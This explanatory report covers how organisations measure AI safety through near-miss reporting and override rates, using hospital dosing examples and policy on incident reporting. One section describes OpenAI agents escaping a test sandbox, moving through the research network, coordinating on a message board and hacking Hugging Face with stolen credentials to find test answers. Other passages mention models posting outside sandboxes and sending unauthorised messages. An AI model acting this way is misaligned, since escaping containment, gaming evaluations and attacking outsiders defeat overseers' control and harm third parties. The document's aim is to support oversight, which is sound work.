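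A newer American definition is based on control of the AI system. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The murder tip would probably count as a full incident, because the agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders. A wrong dose recommendation would be neither an incident nor a near miss, because the dosing tool was doing what the hospital had asked, although it did it badly.

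An organisation has to specify the event it wants to count. The invented hospital's tool makes 2,400 errors a year, and most are near misses in the broad sense. In the calculations below, "near miss" means only a wrong dose that a nurse stops at the bedside, which happens 120 times a year.

### From noticing an error to fixing its cause

Suppose the tool recommends twice the right dose, but the amount is still below the dose ceiling. The doctor and the pharmacist both miss the mistake, and a nurse notices and stops it at the bedside. For this near miss to make the hospital safer, the nurse has to recognise the AI tool's part in the error and report it. The hospital then has to triage the report, investigate and change something.

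Wrong AI outputs are hard to notice because they often look reasonable. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it, he says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, makes this worse. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that plausible errors come to seem normal before anyone recognises them as hazards. Their perspective piece does not measure how often this happens, but it suggests that near-miss reports will under-represent subtle errors relative to glaring ones.

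The nurse may then blame the wrong thing. MedStar lets staff mark a possible AI problem in its ordinary safety reporting system, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because people may attribute the problem to something else. Patients are even less likely to link a problem to AI, because they often cannot see that an AI tool was involved. The invented hospital could avoid some of these mistakes by having its prescribing software attach the AI tool's name and version to every report about a dose the tool suggested.

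Reporting takes time, and staff may fear getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. As'ad writes that workload, fear and the local reporting culture suppress near-miss reports more than reports of harm. Somebody usually has to explain harm in writing, but a nurse who cancels a mistaken dose can carry on with the shift without reporting it.

Triage is the process of deciding which reports to examine more closely. If every output had a "thumbs down" button, the hospital would hear about more errors but learn little about each one. If staff pressed it for a quarter of the tool's 200 monthly errors, reviewers would receive 50 flags a month, most without an explanation. They would need a way to separate serious errors, such as a doubled dose, from complaints about rounding.

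An investigator has to reconstruct what the doctor saw and why each earlier check failed. This requires the version of the tool, the patient data it received and the recommendation as it appeared on the screen. If the supplier has since updated the tool, the investigator may not be able to reproduce the error.

Systematic reviews cited by As'ad found that only a minority of reported incidents led hospitals to change their systems. He proposes measuring the proportion of near misses that lead to a corrective action within 90 days, then the proportion of those actions still in place at 180 days. If a hospital acted on three of six reports within 90 days and two of those changes were still in place at 180 days, the figures would be 50% and 67%. They would show whether the hospital responds to reports, but As'ad says they cannot show whether the response prevents harm.

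A slow response also discourages the next report. If the nurse hears nothing for four months, reporting the next doubled dose will seem like wasted effort.

### Aviation's example and what hospitals have built

Designers of reporting schemes often use aviation as a starting point. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, did so on 28 October 2026 when he proposed a small international pilot programme for AI incident reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

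The best-known aviation scheme was set up after a TWA airliner hit a mountain while descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way of warning TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no such power, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what others can learn from. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

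Confidential reporting with published lessons suits near misses because the people involved are often the only witnesses. If they expect punishment, they can keep quiet, and nobody else will find out. Confidentiality makes speaking up less risky, and publishing the lessons gives people a reason to report.

One advantage with AI is that a developer's logs can provide a second source of evidence. But the potential reporter is often an organisation concerned about legal liability. Ratwani says that suppliers of electronic health records typically write contracts that leave hospitals with the liability, and he sees something similar happening with AI. A hospital that documents a near miss could therefore be creating evidence against itself. In *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), Joyce, Economou and Silcox suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share such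 information.

A white paper from Duke University's Duke-Margolis health policy institute and Duke Health's AI governance programme describes how the hospital network reports AI safety events. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, added an AI flag to its existing safety report form so that staff would not have to learn a second system. When somebody ticks the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The reviewer records the cause, the remedy and how much harm the event could have done, even if it did none.

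Duke also keeps a separate record of concerns that are not safety events, such as an awkward interface or possible unfairness. Its dashboards show issues and safety events by tool, location and severity, with counts adjusted for volume so that a tool does not look dangerous just because it is used heavily. This covers triage and investigation well, but it still depends on someone at the bedside realising that AI was involved, which is the weakness Ratwani sees in MedStar's version.

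*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission (the main American hospital accreditor) and CHAI (an industry coalition), recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting, in which an independent body receives reports and shares lessons without naming the hospital. Hospitals would first record the event internally, then send details without patients' identities through existing channels such as federally listed Patient Safety Organizations. The guidance gives unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a large drop in performance after an update as examples of how AI could contribute to harm or a near miss.

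The guidance also openly presents voluntary reporting as a way to reduce the need for regulation. That may attract hospitals, but reluctant ones don't have to report, and a hospital that doesn't report would look the same as a safe one. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification. Blinded reporting was one of seven elements in the original guidance, but Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* does not list it among the five areas of the certification standards. The standards may still cover some of it under monitoring.

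### Estimating how many go unreported

*Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare comparison between staff reports and automatic detection at an eye hospital in Japan. The hospital used an AI checker to confirm the patient's identity, the side of the operation and the type of replacement lens. The checker was a safeguard against human errors, such as preparing the wrong lens.

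In 18,767 operations before the hospital installed the checker, staff reported 9 near misses (0.048%). In 18,762 operations afterwards, the checker detected 30 (0.16%), of which 26 involved the wrong lens and 4 a surgical drape on the wrong side. If the true rate was the same in both periods and the checker caught everything, staff had been reporting about 30% of near misses.

That assumes a lot, because the method of counting changed at the same time as the period, so a real rise in mistakes would look the same as better detection. The checker may also have logged mistakes that a nurse would have corrected seconds later without considering them near misses. And the researchers were evaluating their own system at a single hospital. A stronger design would have compared staff reports with the checker's logs for the same operations.

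Errors that staff failed to stop rose from one to five, possibly by chance, though Tabuchi and colleagues think better detection is the more likely explanation. Better detection can't fully explain the rise, because staff had not used the checker in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the checker kept flagging that the surgeon was about to inject anaesthetic into the wrong eye, and a nurse tried eight times to pass on the warning without success. If the surgeon had listened, the hospital would have recorded another near miss. The patient suffered no lasting effects.

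Tabuchi and colleagues suggest that future studies use capture–recapture, an ecological method for counting animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If the second batch includes a third of the marked fish, it probably contains about a third of all the fish.

The invented hospital can use staff reports as the first catch and an audit as the second. Over a year, nurses report 6 near misses. Auditors who read patient charts without seeing the reports find 40, and 2 of these are among the 6 that nurses reported. The audit found a third of the reported near misses, so it probably found about a third of the unreported ones too. With $n_1$ reports, $n_2$ audit findings and an overlap of $m$, the estimated total is:

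$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{6 \times 40}{2} = 120$$

The reporting fraction is the share of near misses that staff report. Here it is 6 out of 120, or 5%.

The estimate happens to match the true total, but an overlap of 2 makes it very unstable. If the audit had included one more of the reported events, the estimate would have been 80, and with one fewer it would have been 240. The table shows how likely each overlap is when the true total is 120, nurses report 6 and an independent audit finds 40.

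| Events in both lists | Estimated near misses | Estimated reporting fraction | Chance of this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | No estimate | 8% |
| 1 | 240 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 2 | 120 | 5% | 34% |
| 3 | 80 | 7.5% | 22% |
| 4 | 60 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 or 6 | 48 or 40 | 12.5% or 15% | 2% |

The hospital would get the right answer only about a third of the time. Statisticians often correct for small samples by adding one to each count before calculating and then subtracting one from the result. Here the correction gives a total of about 95, which is another sign that an estimate based on two matches is unreliable. Ten similar hospitals that pooled a year of data could expect about 20 matches, and one more or one fewer would then change the estimate by only about 5%.

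More data would not help if the two lists tend to contain the same events. A tenfold overdose is easy for both a nurse to notice and an auditor to find in the charts, while a slightly high dose may escape both. This makes the overlap too large, so the hospital underestimates the number of near misses and overestimates the share that get reported. An audit that independently checks every dose on randomly chosen shifts would reduce this problem, but it would cost more.

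### Interpreting a change in the number of reports

The hospital receives six near-miss reports a year. With the same test as for serious harms, it would need about six months for a 79% chance of detecting a tripling of near misses, compared with nine days if nurses reported every one. Six months is much shorter than the 30 months it would need with a perfect count of serious harms, but the updated tool would cause an average of 1.8 serious harms in those six months.

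This assumes that nurses keep reporting 5% of near misses. Suppose the update raises near misses from 10 a month to 30, and the extra work leaves nurses so little time that they report only 1 in 60. The hospital would still receive one report every two months, so it would not notice the increase. The share of near misses reported could well fall just when the tool gets worse, because cancelling wrong doses takes up time that nurses need for reporting.

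A rise in reports can also be mistaken for a decline in safety, because better reporting raises the count even if the tool stays the same. As'ad calls this the central dilemma for hospital leaders, who cannot tell from a count alone whether safety is getting worse or reporting is improving.

As'ad recommends dividing reports by a suitable denominator, such as doses dispensed, and plotting the rate on a control chart. The chart shows whether the rate has changed by more than chance would explain, but not whether the tool or the nurses caused the change. The hospital should also consider harm rates and surveys of staff attitudes. The framework is conceptual, and As'ad demonstrates it with made-up data.

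Repeating the audit with the same effort each year would help to distinguish the two. If reports rise from 6 to 18 while the audit again finds about 40 near misses, staff are probably reporting more. If reports stay at 6 while the audit finds 120, the tool has probably become more dangerous without any change in the number of reports.

As'ad's severity-weighted Near Miss Index needs similar caution. Reviewers score the worst reasonable outcome of each event on a four-point scale from minor to catastrophic, and the hospital adds up the scores. If the scores run from 1 to 4, four minor near misses count as much as one that could have killed somebody. The index also goes up when staff report more.

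Managers can easily reduce the number of reports by making reporting unpleasant. As'ad advises against using charts to rank wards, because a ward with many reports may be one where nurses trust their manager, and they would learn to stop reporting if it were ranked last.

An accurate count of near misses does no good if people misread it. When a nurse stops ten wrong doses, the earlier safeguards have failed ten times. The relief that Travers worried about has some basis, because those catches show that the bedside check can work. But the count leaves out any wrong doses the nurse missed, so readers cannot tell from it what share the check catches.

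When staff repeatedly catch an AI tool's errors before they cause harm, people can come to trust the tool more than they should. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. For example, a doctor who sees no harm month after month may read the tool's recommendations less carefully, leaving more errors for a nurse to catch.

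### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had an early warning before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the policy group Encode AI, said there that OpenAI seemed to have carried on with "business as usual". What the company understood at the time is still unclear.

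OpenAI's models were taking an internal test of their hacking ability, and the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. A sandbox (an isolated test environment) was supposed to contain them, and its only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

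According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack.

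The break-in was an adverse event, whereas a model leaving its sandbox without harming anyone is a near miss. OpenAI had disclosed a near miss of this kind the day before it announced its role in the breach. A different model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the company paused it.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach within limits that OpenAI had set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their report could therefore explain much about the agents but much less about why earlier signs had not led OpenAI to stop.

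### What the law requires developers to report

California already had an incident-reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

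According to KQED and Mission Local, the law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models. The breach injured nobody and began during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes. A spokesperson for the office said that lawmakers had not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it left out a case in which hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company.

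According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so even a qualifying report might not reach the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after opposing an earlier, stricter California bill.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so near misses generally do not qualify. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with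 competitors, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026.

GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would close the gaps that the breach exposed in California. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and someone would check that the developer had made the promised repairs. GovAI also recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports.

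Mandatory reporting and legal protection can coexist. US aviation investigates accidents through a compulsory system and collects reports of many near misses through NASA's voluntary one. For AI, it is difficult to decide which near misses to report. An agent may test a blocked connection thousands of times in a day, and a regulator who received a report of every attempt would soon have to ignore most of them. A successful escape from a sandbox is a much clearer trigger for a report, whatever the agent does next.

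### The American response in October 2026

The US federal government took several steps after the summer's incidents, most of them voluntary. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed an accord that commits the companies to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". On 4 October he announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force. (A presidential order had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

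The group took a harder tone on 10 October, after Anthropic disclosed the murder tip and the visa applications. It called reporting incidents and repairing the damage a national security duty, and said it would not tolerate late reports. The statement specified no penalties, according to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The practices that NIST and its partners published six days later include reporting, but they are voluntary too.

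A penalty for late reporting also needs to specify when the reporting period begins. TRT Haber accuses Anthropic of concealing the murder tip from the police for more than two months, but for most of that time the company had not yet found it. If the period begins with the event, a developer that finds an old incident in its records is already late, so it might prefer not to search. Beginning the period at discovery would let a developer avoid penalties by never searching. Requiring regular searches and beginning the period at discovery would avoid both problems.

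Congress is considering a narrower rule, Senate bill S. 5601, which would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*). The bill was still in committee in October and would not cover most hospital near misses.

### Sharing near misses voluntarily

Companies have also proposed a system closer to aviation's. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would warn anyone affected and look for safeguards that had failed at several organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* adds that SAFE might publish reusable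 tests and detection rules, and that no single supplier would control its findings.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part. Breaches make the news, but nobody publishes accounts of agents that probe a boundary and fail. Other organisations running similar agents could use that information before one of theirs succeeds. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) described SAFE in early August, when it was still a draft open for comment, so its value depended on how many members would eventually report embarrassing incidents.

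The leading developers already had a smaller exchange of their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they used the agreement were unclear. An outsider therefore could not tell whether an escape at one company would have led it to warn the others.

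Since the breach, Meta and Google have disclosed that their AI systems also hacked other organisations. On 16 September, OpenAI announced six further incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Nobody knows what fraction of such incidents developers disclose. In principle, researchers could estimate it by capture–recapture, using the overlap between the incidents that developers disclose and those that outsiders discover. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. But the two lists are not independent, because discovery by outsiders often prompts disclosure. This would inflate the overlap and make developers seem more forthcoming than they are.

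## Override rates

A person overrides an AI system when they reject, change or interrupt what it recommends or does. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations or actions that a person could have overridden. Software can record overrides as people work, whereas near-miss reports depend on somebody deciding to write them. A hospital with suitable software can check the rate every morning with almost no effort, but finding out whether a high rate is a good or bad sign takes a lot more work.

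### What the software has to record

Suppose the dosing tool recommends 5 mg of a blood thinner, and the doctor clicks "accept" but changes the dose to 4 mg on the next screen. Software that records only clicks on a "reject" button will miss this override. The hospital can find such changes only if it stores both the recommended dose and the dose the doctor finally signed. Storing both also lets staff decide later how big a change has to be before it counts as an override, since a doctor who changes 98 mg to 100 mg has probably just rounded to the nearest tablet.

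*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum records that a clinical AI tool should keep. For the dosing tool, these would include whether the patient was eligible for a recommendation, whether the tool was working at the time, whether the recommendation appeared on a screen, who saw it and what that person did next. They would also include the tool's version and the reason for any override. The framework is conceptual, and two of its authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software, but the hospital needs most of these records to calculate an override rate.

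Suppose a hospital's AI tool makes 2,000 recommendations in a month and doctors open 1,600 of them. They click "reject" on 200 and edit another 100 without clicking it. The hospital could report an override rate of 10%, 12.5%, 15% or 18.75%, depending on whether it counts the edits as overrides and whether it divides by all recommendations or only those opened.

| Counted as overrides | Divided by | Override rate |
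|---|---|---|
| 200 rejections | 2,000 recommendations made | 10% |
| 200 rejections | 1,600 recommendations opened | 12.5% |
| 200 rejections and 100 silent edits | 1,600 recommendations opened | 19% |
| 200 rejections, 100 silent edits and 400 ignored | 2,000 recommendations made | 35% |

The third row fits the definition used here, because a doctor can't override a recommendation without seeing it. But researchers often count ignored advice as overridden, which would give 35%. A supplier that wanted to show how much doctors trust its tool would probably quote 10%. Only the last row includes doctors who bypass the tool altogether, and only if the tool still runs.

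A software change can also affect the rate. If the hospital began to require a typed reason for each rejection, some doctors would save time by clicking "accept" and then editing the dose. The first two rates would fall, even though the doctors disagreed with the tool as often as before.

### Two sites with the same rate

Suppose two hospital sites use the dosing tool. Each receives 2,000 recommendations a month, of which 200 are wrong, and doctors open every recommendation and make no silent edits. Doctors at each site override 200 recommendations, so both sites report an override rate of 10%.

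| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 40 of 1,800 | 180 of 1,800 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 180 |

Site A's doctors catch 80% of the errors and rarely reject good advice. Site B's doctors reject 10% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones, which is what would happen if they chose the 200 rejections at random. They let 180 wrong doses a month through to the pharmacist and the nurse, more than four times as many as site A.

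To tell the sites apart, somebody has to take a sample of recommendations and work out which were correct. Site B's override rate matches the tool's 10% error rate, which might reassure a manager, but the match doesn't show that doctors are rejecting the incorrect recommendations. Control limits wouldn't help, since they flag changes in the rate and site B's rate may have been steady for years.

### What hospitals learned from medication alerts

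Researchers have studied override rates for years in medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that might, for example, interact badly with another. An override here means going ahead despite the warning. Most of these studies predate current AI tools, but they are still the largest body of evidence on what an override rate can and can't show.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but that share depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for suggestions based on a patient's age and 2.2% for those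 based on kidney function.

A high override rate for duplicate-drug alerts would mainly be a reason to fix the alerts, but the same rate for kidney alerts would be a reason to worry about patients. A hospital that pooled the two would not learn the override rate for either type of alert.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The 46.2% is the review's figure for the Nanji study, which originally reported 73.3%. It is also below the rate for each of the three alert types that the review lists for that study (51.9%, 68.2% and 81.9%), so it must include other kinds of alert or be a mistake.

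Appropriateness is also hard to judge. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, so this agreement doesn't make results comparable across studies. The most common reasons doctors gave for overrides were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A reviewer can look up past tolerance in the patient's record, but for "will monitor" they also have to check whether anyone did the monitoring.

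*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) covers only interaction alerts. Override rates in its 34 studies ranged from 55% to 98%. In the largest study, prescribers at ten American sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts.

The bottom of that range also depends on definitions. Two of the papers report the same number of alerts, 24,849, from two outpatient sites in Massachusetts over 36 months. These are almost certainly the same alerts, yet one paper counts 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%). Villa Zapata and colleagues suspect that inconsistent definitions explain part of the variation between studies, and they question whether the override rate is the right metric. They would rather count alerts associated with reports of harm, though they concede that linking the two is difficult. They also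 cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, which is some evidence that the distinction between appropriate and inappropriate overrides matters to patients.

Watching people work avoids some of the problems with logs. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. An observer may notice when a prescriber dismisses a warning without reading it, whereas a log would record this the same way as a considered override. But people may read more carefully while someone is watching, and few hospitals could afford monthly observation.

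A small group of doctors can also account for much of a hospital's override rate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Of the 584 prescribers, 40 triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. The researchers judged 289 overrides and found only 29.4% appropriate, and doctors who overrode less often did so appropriately only slightly more of the time. Retraining the 40 could have dealt with only about half of the overrides, and most of the rest were probably inappropriate too.

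The share of overrides judged appropriate can also depend on which prescribers a study samples. Slight and colleagues, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed eight overrides of interaction alerts from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate, but that figure may not hold for prescribers who override less often.

These studies examined only overrides, not the alerts that doctors accepted. The same review at the two invented sites would show that 80% of site A's overrides were right, compared with 10% of site B's. That would be useful, but it would not show how many wrong doses each site's doctors had accepted, which matters most for patients.

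*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a study with a better design, in which researchers judged 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they hadn't. Only 28 of the 382, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't apply to alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed all these alerts unread would nearly always have been right, and would have learned to dismiss later alerts unread too.

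### A rate that fell from 88% to 33%

A fall in the override rate doesn't show that people's decisions have improved if the rate can't measure how good those decisions are. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports as its main result that a new framework cut the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%, and says this indicates better agreement with clinicians.

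No clinician overrode anything in the study. The researchers took 6,689 past cases of heart and circulatory disease from a hospital database and had a language model diagnose each one. A formula then decided whether to "override" the diagnosis. It combined the model's stated confidence $C$, the similarity $D$ between its diagnosis and the one doctors had recorded, and a score $L$ for the length of the answer:

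$$S = w_c C + w_s D + w_l L$$

A diagnosis counted as overridden if the total $S$ fell below a threshold. The weights and the threshold depended on the model's own assessment of how clear its explanation was. The researchers attribute the fall in the rate to repeatedly adjusting the formula and its thresholds.

The formula can accept a confident diagnosis of suitable length even if it barely resembles the recorded one. When the model rated its own explanation as highly transparent, the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold was 0.55. A diagnosis with full confidence ($C = 1$), a suitable length ($L = 1$) and a similarity of 0.1, the minimum in the formula, would score 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73 and count as a success.

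The similarity score also requires the recorded diagnosis, which doesn't exist yet for a new patient, so a hospital could not use the formula as tested to decide whether to trust the model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated its own transparency, and they plan to compare their results with physicians' overrides in live use.

That comparison would need to include whether each recommendation was correct. Suppose site A's override rate fell from 10% to 8%, or from 200 overrides a month to 160. If doctors had stopped rejecting the 40 correct recommendations, the fall would be an improvement. If they had instead stopped catching 40 of the 160 errors, the rate would still have fallen to 8%, but twice as many wrong doses would get past them. To show that a lower rate was a success, researchers would need evidence that real clinicians rejected fewer correct recommendations without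 accepting more wrong ones.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

People can also fail to check an automated system properly because of alert fatigue, which is declining attention to warnings because too many are irrelevant. In a hospital, alert fatigue usually raises the override rate because doctors dismiss warnings, while automation bias usually lowers it because they accept recommendations. The same doctor can dismiss a drug interaction alert and, within a minute, accept a wrong dose from the AI tool. If the hospital combined alerts and recommendations into one override rate, the two failures could offset each other and the rate could look normal.

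*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues point out that a high override rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. If fatigue were the only cause, doctors would probably override every type of alert at a similar rate. Where the rates differ a lot, as they did in the hospital Nanji and colleagues studied, doctors may be reading the alerts and misjudging some of them. In that case, cutting the number of alerts would do little good and might remove some that mattered, but explaining the danger more clearly could help.

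One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it clearly improves on the override rate because it requires someone to judge whether the responses were appropriate.

The measure could still mislead if the hospital reported it as a single figure. At site A, doctors respond appropriately to 1,920 of the 2,000 recommendations (they reject 160 wrong ones and accept 1,760 correct ones), or 96%. Site B's figure is 82%. But doctors who accepted every recommendation without checking would score 90%, because 90% of the recommendations are correct. Site B could thus raise its score if its doctors stopped checking, even though all 200 errors would then get through. The hospital should report responses to wrong and correct recommendations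 separately.

A recent test directly measured how people respond to wrong outputs from an AI agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), as the developer site Hyrax reports. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, gives the same percentages.

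The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from roughly 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with alert fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation because the testers performed poorly even early on. Some may have trusted the agent too much from the start, and others may not have recognised the dangerous commands. With permission prompts, unlike medication alerts, fatigue and automation bias both lead people to approve the AI's requests.

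Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify a change to it. A fair comparison would also need the number of safe commands that the classifier and the testers each blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands and be useless. Even so, the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89% is very large, and the testers' figure is broadly consistent with the simulations at MedStar Health in which 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI draft.

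### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. When auto mode first appeared, Resilient Cyber discussed an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The share of prompts that users rejected therefore fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands, or users may have been paying less attention, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

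A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The test with dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Hyrax reports that users reject the agent's plans far more often, 39% of the time. It infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong programming library. Nobody has reported how many dangerous plans users catch.

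Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. Meanwhile, users with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

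Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. An organisation that tracked only approvals would think these users had stopped supervising the agent, and one that tracked only interruptions would think they were supervising it more closely. Experienced users may also differ from less experienced ones in other ways, because people who reach 750 sessions are likely to be enthusiasts with harder projects.

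Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't check these categories by reading the conversations. An organisation that wants to use interruptions as a safety indicator would have to separate out those in which the agent was about to do something harmful.

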